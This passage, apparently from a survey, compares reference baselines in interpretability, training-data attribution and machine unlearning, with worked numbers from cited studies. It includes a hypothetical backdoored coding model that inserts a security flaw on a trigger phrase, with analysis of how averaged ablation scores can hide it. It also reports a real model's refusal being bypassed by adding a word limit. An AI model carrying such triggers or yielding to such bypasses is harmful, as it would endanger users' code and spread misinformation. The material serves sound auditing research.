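They also searched for circuits by ablating everything outside each candidate. Among circuits with 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections, the best one under optimal ablation had a loss 32 percent lower than the best under matched prompts, 62 percent lower than under mean ablation and 88 percent lower than under resampling. A small part of the network can apparently do more of the task than earlier tests suggested.

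Optimal ablation also makes the circuit that Wang and colleagues worked out by hand look better against circuits found by search. Under optimal ablation, the search found circuits of the same size with a loss only 29 percent lower. Under the other substitutes, it found smaller circuits with losses 84 to 85 percent lower. Li and Janson count this in favour of their method, arguing that people who studied the circuit closely had probably found the important parts. But constants fitted to the published circuit could also narrow the gap by compensating for parts that it lacks.

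What counts as optimal also depends on choices such as whether the constant can vary with position in the prompt. Li and Janson fitted a separate constant for each position when they ablated single components, but one constant for all positions when they tested circuits. In the compiled program from the previous section, separate constants would reproduce the position information perfectly, so the connection that carries it would seem unnecessary. A single constant could not reproduce it, so the connection would belong to the circuit.

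### A generic subject in place of noise

Li and Janson then returned to the experiments on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They replaced the subject's embeddings with a fitted constant instead of adding noise to them. In their conference slides, a generic placeholder replaces "Paris" in the prompt "Paris is the capital of". They then restored parts of the network, as Meng and colleagues had done. They fitted the constants on 60 percent of the prompts and tested on the rest.

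The constant did more damage than the noise. It lowered the average probability of the right answer from 30.6 percent to 8.7 percent, while the noise lowered it to 12.3 percent. This doesn't contradict the proof, because noise is a partial ablation and leaves some information about the subject in place.

The constant also distinguished more clearly between layers. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token of the prompt recovered 42.6 percent of the lost probability with the constant, while the peak with noise was 20.2 percent. Around layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7 percent with the constant and 7.0 percent with noise. Some of the higher peak may come from the fitting, since Li and Janson chose the constant for each restored component to maximize recovery, but that can't explain the lower recovery in the middle layers.

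The table shows the recovery from restoring a window of five MLP layers, which is directly relevant to the claim that the last token of the subject is a special site.

| Damage to the subject | Restored at all subject tokens | Restored at the last subject token only |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 33.8% | 19.3% |
| Optimal constant | 35.2% | 11.1% |

With noise, the last subject token alone accounts for more than half of the full recovery, but with the constant it accounts for less than a third. Li and Janson conclude that earlier subject tokens may matter more than previously thought. But when Zhang and Nanda replaced noise with a swapped subject, the last token became more important relative to the middle ones. The two comparisons aren't identical, because Zhang and Nanda added up separate effects while Li and Janson restored all the tokens together. Still, two attempts to improve on noise changed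 the last token's estimated importance in opposite directions, so better substitutes don't necessarily lead to the same answer.

### Can the constant repair the model?

Fitting a constant to minimize loss resembles training, and training can make a model do things it didn't do before. Suppose component C normally supplies the answer, and a backup component takes over only when C's output falls below some threshold. The best constant for C is then a value below the threshold, which activates the backup. The loss gap is near zero, so C looks unimportant even though it supplied the answer in every ordinary run.

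Li and Janson acknowledge this risk, writing that their method "may elicit mechanisms that were not previously used". They consider it unlikely on complex tasks, because a model that kept many dormant mechanisms would be wasting capacity. By contrast, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, describe redundancy as common even in transformers whose training gave no special reason for it.

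Li and Janson tested how far the constants could go by fitting them to random circuits of about the same size as the ones their search had found. If fitting alone could produce the behaviour, random circuits should do well too. These are the losses on the indirect object task:

| Substitute outside the circuit | Random circuits | Circuit found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.529 | 0.264 |
| Resample | 6.527 | 1.779 |
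| Matched prompt | 4.264 | 0.191 |
| Optimal | 2.723 | 0.176 |

The constants lowered the random circuits' loss by 40 percent compared with mean ablation. But that loss was still about fifteen times that of the circuit found by search, so fitting constants can't create the behaviour from arbitrary parts. This rules out the worst version of the objection. It is weaker evidence about an otherwise correct circuit that lacks one or two components, where a good constant has much less to make up for. Li and Janson also stopped the fitting after 200 batches instead of the usual 10,000, although a smaller check suggested that further fitting would not have helped the random circuits much.

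They limited the potential for repair by using one constant per component. A separate constant for each connection would carry no more information about the input, but they thought it might add to the model's computing capacity. Another option is to train a network with dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero so that later components learn to treat zero as missing information. Zero ablation would then measure deletion fairly, but in a different model, and dropout training favors spreading each task over many redundant components.

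### Least damage by which measure?

In 2024, Pochinkov and colleagues proposed a way to reduce damage that takes less compute because it requires no fitting. Their method, "peak ablation", sets each neuron to its most common value. Their reasoning is close to Li and Janson's. They expect a neuron to sit at some default value when nothing relevant is present, so a substitute far from that value adds noise as well as removing information. They removed randomly chosen neurons from the attention layers of four models and measured accuracy. Results for three of the models appear below, including those for the best of their resampling variants, which used activations from random inputs.

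| Model (accuracy when intact) | Neurons removed | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (60.1%) | 50% | 51.3% | 49.7% | 48.0% | 27.0% |
| ViT, an image classifier (80.3%) | 50% | 47.7% | 48.7% | 48.7% | 39.3% |
| RoBERTa (73.0%) | 50% | 52.6% | 51.1% | 48.7% | 24.8% |
| RoBERTa (73.0%) | 90% | 6.4% | 10.5% | 11.2% | 7.6% |

None of the simple substitutes does the least damage in general. Peak ablation does the least damage to Mistral, but in the image classifier the differences among peak, mean and zero ablation are within the noise. In RoBERTa the order reverses once 90 percent of the neurons are removed. At that point the least damaging reference also depends on the measure, because zero ablation gives the highest accuracy while resampling from random tokens gives the lowest prediction loss.

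Optimal ablation avoids this by finding the best constant for each case, but someone must still choose the loss. Li and Janson compare the ablated model's predictions with the intact model's, so a component that makes the model less accurate still gets a positive gap, because it helps determine what the model predicts. If they compared the ablated model's predictions with the correct answers instead, the same component would get a negative gap, because removing it would lower the loss.

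Recent papers that cite optimal ablation don't always use it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) call zero "an arbitrary value to the model" and list optimal ablation among the alternatives, but they used zero ablation for the main experiments and mean ablation as a check. They extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models. When the circuits consisted of whole attention heads and MLPs, ablating a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task about as much as ablating another task's circuit did. With one method of finding circuits, the difference averaged only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy.

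Both gave the same conclusions, so an oddity of zero probably doesn't explain the result. But both can spoof, and the shared components were mostly MLPs, which later layers rely on for many purposes. Optimal constants would help show whether the circuits share information that every task needs or whether the substitutes simply disrupt the model. The computation required may be one obstacle. Six tasks and six circuits make 36 combinations per model, and each would need its own fitted constants at every circuit size. Li and Janson themselves consider refitting impractical for search methods that test connections one at a time.

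### A rare and dangerous behaviour

The loss gap is an average over a dataset, which is a problem for anyone looking for behaviour that is rare but serious. Suppose a coding model inserts a security flaw when the prompt contains a certain phrase. One component outputs 1 when the phrase is present and 0 otherwise. The model inserts the flaw with a probability of 99 percent in the first case and 1 percent in the second, and intermediate outputs would give intermediate probabilities. The component's loss gap depends heavily on the prompts:

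| Prompts | Gap under optimal ablation | Gap under zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix, phrase in 1 of 1,000 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |
| Half with the phrase, half without | 0.64 | 2.25 |
| All with the phrase | 0 | 4.5 |

In the ordinary mix, a constant close to 0 is right for 999 prompts out of 1,000, so the one failure barely changes the average. Using only prompts with the phrase is worse, because the component then outputs 1 every time and the best constant is also 1. The ablated model keeps inserting the flaw, so under optimal ablation the measured effect is zero even though the component causes the flaw. The same would happen with mean ablation. Zero ablation does reveal the effect, but only because zero happens to be the component's "off" value, which an auditor would not know in advance.

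The auditor can avoid this by fitting the constant on ordinary prompts and measuring the damage separately on prompts with the phrase, where the gap would be about 4.4. An auditor who doesn't know the phrase could look at the largest gaps on individual prompts instead of the average, but this works only if the phrase occurs in the sample.

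## The view that the reference is a model trained without the data

The references discussed so far all replace something that can't simply be removed. Training data seems to avoid this difficulty, because developers can leave any example out of the dataset and train a new model without it. Many researchers therefore treat the retrained model as the right reference for training data, and judge faster methods by how well they predict it.

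The simplest version is leave-one-out, which researchers usually estimate with an influence function to avoid retraining the model for every example. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to machine learning in 2017.

### How an influence function works

Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over N examples. Removing an example z means lowering its weight in that average from 1/N to zero. An influence function calculates how the best parameters start to move as the weight begins to fall, and assumes that they keep moving at the same rate until it reaches zero. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, derive the resulting change in the loss on a test input:

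test loss without z − test loss with z ≈ (1/N) × g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

- g_z is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the parameters. It gives the direction in which the parameters drift once z no longer holds them in place.
- H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the current parameters. Multiplying by its inverse makes the drift large in directions that the data barely constrain and small in directions that they constrain tightly.
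- g_test is the gradient of the loss on the test input, which converts the drift into a change in test loss.
- 1/N is the weight that z loses.

As in leave-one-out, a positive result means that z was helping.

In a simple example, a model has one parameter, θ, and predicts θ for every input. The training values are 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the loss on a value y is ½(θ − y)², so the best θ is the average, 3. To estimate the effect of removing the 6, we need the gradient of its loss, 3 − 6 = −3, and the Hessian, which is 1. The influence function predicts that θ will move by −3/4, to 2.25. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives 2. The estimate moves θ too little because it ignores the weight that the other examples gain when the 6 is removed. With a thousand examples, this error would be negligible.

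The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reaches it. Both hold for logistic regression with a suitable penalty on large parameters. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) compared influence estimates with retraining and found a correlation of 0.999 for a logistic regression and 0.032 for a small neural network.

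### Which retrained model?

Bae and colleagues divided the discrepancy in neural networks into five parts. Two are approximation errors, from treating the model as linear and from computing H⁻¹ inexactly. The other three come from differences in the reference, and they were larger in every neural network tested.

1. A neural network has many sets of parameters that fit the data about equally well. Retraining from a fresh start may reach a different one, whereas the influence function starts from the finished model.
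2. The Hessian of a neural network often has no usable inverse, so researchers add a small number λ to its diagonal. This is equivalent to penalizing any movement away from the finished model's parameters.
3. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. If they resume training without z, much of the change comes from the extra training and has nothing to do with z.

"The model trained without z" could therefore mean a model trained from scratch or one trained further from the finished parameters, and the two can differ. Bae and colleagues removed 20 random images of handwritten digits, one at a time, and compared the influence estimates with the results of both kinds of retraining. The table gives the correlations for both, and for a third reference they designed.

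| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the finished model | Proximal Bregman response function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 removals, the scattered values in the first two columns could be mostly noise, but the contrast with the last column is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

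The proximal Bregman response function gives the parameters θ that minimize

(1/N) Σᵢ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θₛ, xᵢ)) − (1/N) L(f(θ, x), t) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

Here θₛ are the finished model's parameters, f gives a model's prediction, and z consists of the input x and the label t. The first term keeps the new model's predictions on the training data close to the finished model's. The Bregman divergence D measures the difference between the two predictions, and for squared error it is the squared difference. The second term favours a high loss L on z, and the third keeps the new model's parameters near the old ones. The function therefore finds a model close to the finished one that makes nearly the same predictions on the training data but does worse on z.

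This procedure with λ set to zero gives θ = 2 for the list 1, 2, 3 and 6, the same as retraining. The two references differ only when a model has many possible solutions or its training is unfinished.

One objection is that someone who wants to know how an example affected a model is asking about a model that never learned from it, not about this neighbour. The neighbour was trained on the example and then pushed to do badly on it, so it may have kept everything else it learned from the example. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, add that the objective is non-standard and tailored to be close to influence functions. On that view, the correlation of 0.97 for the small network partly reflects how Bae and colleagues defined the target.

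Bae and colleagues reply that most people who use influence functions want to find influential or mislabelled examples, which doesn't require predicting the exact outcome of retraining. They also point out that the result of retraining can include the effect of training for longer, which nobody asked about. This is a good defence when the scores only decide which examples a person will inspect. It is much weaker when somebody claims that a model would not have reproduced a passage if the developers had left out a certain book, since that claim is about what training without the book would have produced.

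### The label behind the influence function

*Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) shows that an influence function has a hidden baseline, even though its formula contains only the finished model and the data. For squared error, the influence function removes an example's effect by replacing its label with the model's prediction. In the list above, the model predicts 3, so the 6 becomes a 3. The average of 1, 2, 3 and 3 is 2.25, which is what the influence function predicted.

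With this reference, an example that the model fits perfectly always gets an influence of zero, because its label already matches the prediction. The killer whale's black skin scored zero against a black baseline for the same reason. Deng and colleagues describe a related complaint that influence functions rank confidently predicted training examples as uninfluential.

In simple models, retraining without a perfectly fitted point also gives that point zero influence. For example, deleting the 3 from 1, 2, 3 and 6 leaves the average at 3. Yang and colleagues still find this result unsatisfactory. They fit a curve through several points and show that deleting a perfectly fitted point leaves the curve unchanged, so the point gets no credit for a prediction right next to it. They argue that the point and its neighbours support the prediction jointly.

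In a large network, an influence score of zero can be wrong even by the standard of retraining. If a network trained with squared error has perfectly memorized the label of a cat picture mislabelled as a chair, the influence function gives that picture a score of zero. Continuing to train without the picture changes nothing either, since the finished parameters still fit the remaining data. But a network trained from scratch without it would almost certainly classify the picture as a cat, which shows that the picture was entirely responsible for the original network's "chair" output.

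Yang and colleagues propose a different reference and borrow the idea of a path from integrated gradients. Their method, integrated influence, has four steps for each test input:

1. Adjust the finished model for a few epochs (passes through the data) so that its loss on the test input rises, while a second term keeps its loss on the training data low.
2. Record the adjusted model's predictions for all the training inputs. These become the labels of the baseline dataset, whose inputs are unchanged.
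3. Move the labels in a straight line from the baseline labels back to the real ones, updating the model briefly at each step.
4. At each step, estimate how much each example's change of label altered the test loss, and add up the results.

In symbols, the score of example i is

I(i) = −∫₀¹ G(t) H(t)⁻¹ Jᵢ(t) (dρᵢ/dt) dt

where ρᵢ(t) is the example's label at point t on the path, Jᵢ describes how a change in that label pushes the parameters, and G is the gradient of the test loss. The scores add up to the difference in test loss between the model trained on the real labels and the one trained on the baseline labels. An example that the finished model fits perfectly can now get credit, provided that the adjusted model predicts something else for it.

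They tested the method on 5,000 handwritten digits by training 5,000 networks on random subsets of the data. They predicted each network's loss on a test image by adding up the scores of the examples in its subset, then measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses. Integrated influence scored 0.16, compared with 0.10 for the influence function, 0.11 for TRAK and 0.14 for TracIn, two other gradient-based methods. The test relied on ordinary retraining, so it didn't favour their own baseline, and the improvement is real. But with a correlation of 0.16, even the best of these methods predicted very little about the retrained networks.

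The new reference also differs from a model that lacks the relevant knowledge, because raising the loss on a test image pushes the model towards a wrong answer, much as resample ablation can push it towards the wrong sport. Yang and colleagues used this effect to study an image of a 4 that looks like a 9. They found supporting examples with a baseline model that was less likely to answer "4", and opposing examples with one that was more likely to. The opposing examples were all 9s that resemble a 4. Comparing against either baseline helps explain the model's choice between 4 and 9, but neither baseline shows what a model would do if it had never learned about such digits.

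### One training run or many

Retraining on the same data can also produce a different model each time, because training starts from random parameters and processes the examples in random order. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, conclude that the reference should be a distribution over training runs. Their method compares the distribution of models trained with an example to the distribution of models trained without it.

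They blame the poor record of leave-one-out on noise: "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy." Suppose, for example, that removing an example raises the average test loss by 0.001, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. Detecting the difference at two standard errors would take 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it. Even with a hundred pairs of runs, the measured difference would be mostly chance.

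The low correlations that Bae and colleagues found don't prove that influence functions fail to predict retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, adding the influence function's correction to a finished model gives approximately a random draw from the models trained without the example. Their proof allows a loss with many minima but requires long training with a shrinking step size. They also show in an experiment that common attribution methods can approximate the leave-one-out distribution well. These results partly restore the case for leave-one-out as the target, but the proof doesn't cover models whose training was stopped early.

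Comparing distributions also requires choosing a measure, such as the difference in their means, the difference in their variances, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In a small regression task, removing one example shifted the average prediction most. Removing a different example changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run, and that example had the greatest influence by Wasserstein distance. On handwritten digits, the examples whose removal would most reduce the variance also differed from those that most changed the mean. According to a poster on the same work by Mlodozeniec and Reid, distributional influence was better than classical influence for choosing which training data to discard for image models.

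Averaging over runs measures how an example changes the probability of a behaviour, rather than its effect in a single run. Suppose a harmful behaviour appears in 10 percent of runs without an example and in 30 percent of runs with it. The example makes the behaviour more likely, but about two thirds of pairs of independent runs, one with the example and one without, would show no difference, because the behaviour would appear in both or in neither. A developer who will train again should care about the percentages. A user harmed by one released model may want to know what caused the behaviour in that model, and the percentages can't establish that, just as smoking statistics can't establish what caused one patient's cancer.

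### Starting from the finished model

People who download a model often can't retrain it, because they have the parameters but not the training procedure. Retraining measures how much an example contributed during training. Wei and colleagues argue that people who have only the finished model should instead ask how sensitive it is to the example now.

Their reference is further training. The experimenter continues training the finished model twice, once on the full dataset and once without example i, and compares the results:

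aᵢ = average over random seeds of [output after further training without i − output after further training on everything]

Subtracting the second output removes the effect of longer training, which had distorted the comparison for Bae and colleagues. Averaging over seeds reduces noise from the order of the examples. Unlike the proximal Bregman response function, this reference uses an ordinary training objective.

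Wei and colleagues showed mathematically that several gradient-based methods approximate further training, then tested how well they do so on tables, images and text. The simplest methods, which only compare the gradients of the training and test examples, did well at first but became less accurate as further training continued. Influence functions were steadier but never reached the simple methods' best scores, and all the methods did considerably worse on images and text than on tables. Influence functions had usually looked stronger in tests based on full retraining, so changing the reference can change which method looks best.

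Further training avoids claims about an original training run that the experimenter can't repeat, but the finished model has already learned from the example. The network that memorized "chair" might not forget it after a few more epochs on other pictures. The score also depends on how long the further training lasts, and Wei and colleagues leave open how long it should last.

### Two identical examples

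Leave-one-out has a problem that more training runs can't fix. Suppose a dataset contains two identical examples, A and B, and a model must train on at least one of them to answer a test question. Its test loss is 0.2 if it does and 1.0 if it doesn't.

| Comparison | Change in test loss | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A only | 0 | A gets 0 |
| Remove B only | 0 | B gets 0 |
| Remove A and B together | 0.8 | The pair gets 0.8 |
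| Add A and B in random order and average (Shapley value) | 0.8 in total | A and B get 0.4 each |

If training examples A and B are redundant, removing either one alone changes the model little, so leave-one-out correctly assigns each a small effect. This doesn't show that neither mattered, because removing both could change the model much more. Activation patching can miss redundant components for the same reason.

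The problem extends beyond exact copies. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) analyses a simplified dataset of groups of interchangeable examples, where one example is enough to cover its group. If every group has at least two members, every example has a leave-one-out score of exactly zero. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) illustrates the effect with a small classification problem in which only the example that forms a cluster by itself has a non-zero score.

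A natural remedy is to remove an example together with its near-duplicates, but this requires a rule for what counts as a near-duplicate. Removing copies of one news article is straightforward. As the rule widens to cover paraphrases, other reports of the same event and articles about similar events, the reference approaches a model trained without any data on the subject. The score then measures the importance of the subject much more than that of the original article.

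Shapley values don't require a similarity rule, but they are controversial because they reward copying. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) points out that if somebody copies an entire dataset and adds the copy to the original, the copier gets half of the value for contributing nothing new. The paper proposes crediting data in order of creation, so that the original gets credit before the copy. This makes sense for paying the people who created the data, but less sense for explaining the model, which trained on both copies without information about which came first.

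Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured the effect of near-duplicates in a real language model. They used 1,000 unique question-answer pairs, plus another 100 pairs that each had four near-duplicates, made by replacing one token of the answer. They trained 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters), each on a random half of the records. A record's self-influence is the loss on it in models trained without it minus the loss on it in models trained with it.

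| Type of record | Average self-influence | Similarity of the model's answer to the real one (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | 1.410 | 0.070 |
| With near-duplicates | 0.495 | 0.363 |

The records with near-duplicates had about a third as much self-influence as the others, but the models reproduced their answers far more closely. An auditor who used self-influence to find text that a model might leak would therefore rank the more exposed records as safer. Self-influence didn't fall to zero, partly because the training subsets were random. About one subset in sixteen would lack all four of a record's near-duplicates, and there the model could learn the answer only from the record itself.

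Meeus and colleagues suggest looking at the influence of every training example on a record, not just the record's influence on itself. For unique records, the largest influence was on average nine times the second largest, compared with 1.3 times for records with near-duplicates. They also used this ratio to find natural near-duplicates in a standard collection of photographs.

Someone could also choose a reference that serves their interests. A company accused of training a model on a copied book could use leave-one-out to argue that the book made no difference, when removing it has no effect only because the dataset contains many other copies. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) similarly warns that people acting in bad faith could choose whichever attribution method supports the claim they want to make about the data.

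### Tracing a harmful behaviour to its data

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Goodfire, 2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, examines OLMo 2 7B, an open language model. Late in its development, the model trained on about 378,000 preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected one. Before this stage, the model refused a request to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it still refused the plain request but complied 95 percent of the time when the prompt added "no more than 50 words".

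Suppose an investigator wants to know whether one particular pair helped to cause this. Each reference would give a different kind of answer.

| Reference | What it could show about the pair | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model retrained without the pair | Whether the behaviour depended on this pair | A pair that resembles many others |
| Proximal Bregman response function | Whether making the model slightly worse on the pair weakens the behaviour | Effects of never having learned from the pair |
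| Integrated influence | Whether the choice of accepted response contributed | Any effect of the prompt, which stays in the dataset |
| Distribution over training runs | Whether the pair makes the behaviour more common across runs | What happened in the released model |
| Further training | Whether more training on the pair would strengthen the behaviour now | What the model has already absorbed |
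| Model retrained without the pair and its near-duplicates | Whether the group was necessary | Which member of the group mattered |

Researchers at Goodfire computed how the model's activations differed between a group of harmful responses and a group of refusals. They then ranked the training pairs by how closely the difference in activations between the accepted and rejected responses matched this difference. In many of the top pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. The researchers changed the dataset in three ways, retrained the model from the checkpoint just before the preference stage, and measured harmful responses to 120 real user prompts.

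| Change to the dataset | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Keep those pairs but swap the accepted and rejected responses | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with a response from four of the 20 models that wrote the data | 84% |

The first row is the best evidence that the top-ranked pairs contributed, because the two models it compares differ only in whether those pairs were in the training data. The second row doesn't show that the pairs were responsible for 78 percent of the behaviour, since swapping the responses also trains the model to refuse. The third row comes from removing pairs whether or not they look harmful, so it is more useful for cleaning the dataset than for finding the cause. Leave-one-out would probably have found no effect here, because for each of the 30,000 pairs, thousands of others had a similar effect on the model.

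In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee report that removing data mostly failed with a later OLMo model. They fine-tuned the model on 25,000 documents and looked for the sources of seven behaviours, such as heavy use of bold type and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the 10 or 25 percent of documents with the highest attribution scores and retrained. This generally worked no better than removing random documents, except for refusals of harmful requests. Only about 0.2 percent of the documents combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing the 10 percent with the highest scores didn't make the model use the phrase any less.

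Poor attribution methods can't easily explain all of this. Rosser and Lee also tested the methods on a mixture of 6,000 documents of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless ones. Training on this mixture made 18.7 percent of the model's answers misaligned. Removing the 6,000 documents that another language model rated most suspicious reduced this to zero. Removing documents selected by an influence function reduced it only to 12.2 percent, hardly better than the 13.9 percent from random removal. So at least one method could find the responsible data when a distinct source existed.

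Other studies of this kind of misalignment found influence functions more useful. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used them to select training data that produced higher or lower rates of misalignment, although the scores did not show why those examples mattered or how they interacted. *Concept Influence* (2026) found that removing small influential subsets changed undesirable behaviour predictably. A summary of that paper describes the reverse experiment, in which models trained on only the top 10 to 20 percent of the data could become more "evil" than models trained on all of it. Training on a subset alone shows whether it is enough to produce a behaviour, so it can detect redundant examples that leave-one-out misses. In the example with two copies, training on A alone lowers the loss by the full 0.8.

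Rosser and Lee also fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone, and most of the behaviours still appeared, including a tendency to present both sides of an argument. They lean towards the explanation that the model had learned these behaviours before fine-tuning, as part of a general assistant persona that almost any fine-tuning data brings out. Another possible explanation is that examples throughout the dataset each teach the behaviours slightly, which would be an extreme case of duplication.

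Every retrained model in Rosser and Lee's main experiment began from the same checkpoint, which had already been trained on conversations with assistants. If the model had learned the behaviours by then, removing fine-tuning data could not show where they came from. When Rosser and Lee started from an earlier checkpoint and repeated the test for two behaviours, removing the top-ranked documents was somewhat more effective, especially for telling users that their feelings are valid.

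## What an unlearned model should be compared with

In machine unlearning, developers usually edit a finished model to try to match one retrained without the data to be forgotten (the forget set). Wichert and Sikdar, in *Rethinking Evaluation Methods for Machine Unlearning*, give the usual reason for editing instead of retraining, that retraining is infeasible with datasets and models of today's size. But people want unlearning for several reasons, and the retrained model is the right target for only some of them.

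Suppose a language model learned from a blog post that a woman keeps bees for a living, and she now wants the post's influence removed. When asked for her job, the original model gives the true answer a probability of 0.9. A retain-only model, trained without the post, gives it 0.2, perhaps because other pages mention that she sells honey. Developers try two unlearning methods: method A lowers the probability to 0.0, and method B lowers it to 0.2. Method A does better if the goal is to make the true answer as unlikely as possible, but if the goal is to match the retain-only model, B does so exactly and A lowers the probability too far.

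The unlearned model could also be compared with pure guessing, which would give the true job a probability of 0.25 if a tester offered four choices. Another possible reference is a model trained without any pages about the woman, which might give the true job a probability of 0.05.

| Reference | Probability of the true answer | Gap for A | Gap for B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (a larger gap is better) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | A |
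| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | A |
| Guessing among four answers | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 | B |
| Retain-only model | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | B |
| Model pretrained on filtered data | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | A |

### Privacy, copyright and hazardous knowledge

The retain-only model is the best reference for privacy. A deletion request concerns particular data, and this is the model the developer would have had without them. Its 0.2 doesn't come from the blog post, so a method that leaves 0.2 in place has done what the woman asked, even if she would have liked it to remove more.

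Copyright can call for either of two references. An author who objects to a company's use of her book wants a model like one that never trained on it. An author who objects when the model prints her pages wants it to stop printing them, wherever it learned them. A retain-only model may not satisfy her, because it can still learn passages from reviews and fan sites that quote the book. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper et al., 2024) distinguishes removal, which takes the data's influence out of the model, from suppression, which keeps certain content out of its outputs. Neither guarantees the other, because an output filter leaves the data's influence in the model, and a model retrained without the data can still work out the same content from other sources.

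For hazardous knowledge, the usual reference is chance accuracy, because it hardly matters which documents the model learned from. A developer who wants a model to be useless for making a weapon gains little by removing one set of papers if the textbooks in the retain set teach the same thing. WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, has 3,668 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, so a model without the knowledge should get about 25 percent right. *TULIP* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method, compares the unlearned model with a retain-only model when the task is to forget fictitious people, and with the 25 percent level when the task is to forget hazardous knowledge. Like most such work, it also tests general knowledge, where the original model is the natural reference and a good method changes as little as possible.

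Chance is easy to calculate, but it is the right floor only if the questions contain no hints about their answers. If the longest option tends to be correct, a model can beat the 25 percent expected from guessing without knowing any biology. A model pretrained on filtered data would show the true floor, because it would pick up the same hints without the hazardous knowledge. Training such a model is expensive, and the floor it gives depends on the filter. A narrow filter leaves some of the hazardous knowledge in, while a broad one also removes ordinary biology, so an unlearned model would be penalized for keeping that biology.

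Scores below chance are a warning sign that the model still has the information it was meant to unlearn. A model that got every question wrong would need information about which option was right, and anyone could recover the answers by looking for the options it never picks. Method A would have this defect on a multiple-choice test.

An accuracy of zero can also be superficial. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) adjust only the last layer of image networks, the classifier, which turns internal features into a label. They show that this can bring accuracy on the forget set close to zero while the network still classifies the retained images well. The earlier layers, and whatever they learned from the forgotten images, stay the same. *Unlearning Isn’t Forgetting* similarly reports that many methods for forgetting a whole class of images pass the standard tests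 but leave subtle traces of the class.

### When silence gives something away

Suppose an outsider asks method A's model about a thousand obscure people. It guesses for 999 of them but produces nothing sensible for the beekeeper. The outsider then has good reason to think that she was in the training data and that somebody wanted her removed. If the method has pushed down only the true answer and the outsider can read the model's probabilities, they may find her job by checking a list of common jobs for one with an abnormally low score.

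*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compares unlearned image generators with retain-only models, which were trained on pictures in many artistic styles but not those of Van Gogh, Monet or Picasso. When asked for pictures in Van Gogh's style, the retain-only models didn't reproduce it, but they produced a recognizable style that was consistent across training seeds, with a lot of brown and blue and wavy backgrounds. Two unlearning methods with success rates of 98 and 100 percent on the standard test produced pictures with hardly any style. Someone who noticed that a generator loses its style only when asked for Van Gogh could conclude that its developers had removed him. Cho and colleagues call this a Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it.

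How much it matters that others can detect the removal depends on the goal. If the removed data is about a private person, detection itself leaks information about them. A developer who removes knowledge about pathogens usually has no reason to hide the removal, and may even announce it.

### The forget quality test

Researchers who choose the retain-only model still have to decide how to compare it with the unlearned one. The best-known procedure for language models comes from *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a benchmark by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024). They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned pretrained language models on all 200 authors, then used unlearning methods to try to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them. The retain-only model starts from the same pretrained model and is trained only on the remaining authors. Because the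 authors are invented, the pretraining data can't have supplied facts about them, so the retain-only model is a much cleaner reference than it would be for a real person.

The test has three steps.

1. For each question about a forgotten author, compute the truth ratio, which compares false answers with the true one:

   truth ratio = average of P(false answer)^(1/length) over five false answers ÷ P(true answer, paraphrased)^(1/length)

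The exponents correct for the number of tokens in each answer. For one author, the paraphrased true answer gives her main genre as historical fiction, and a false one gives it as romance. A low ratio means that the model favours the true answer.
2. Do this for the unlearned model and the retain-only model to get two lists of ratios.
3. Compare the lists with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Its statistic is the largest difference, at any cut-off, between the shares of each list's ratios that fall below it. The p-value is the forget quality. A high value means that the test didn't detect a difference between the models.

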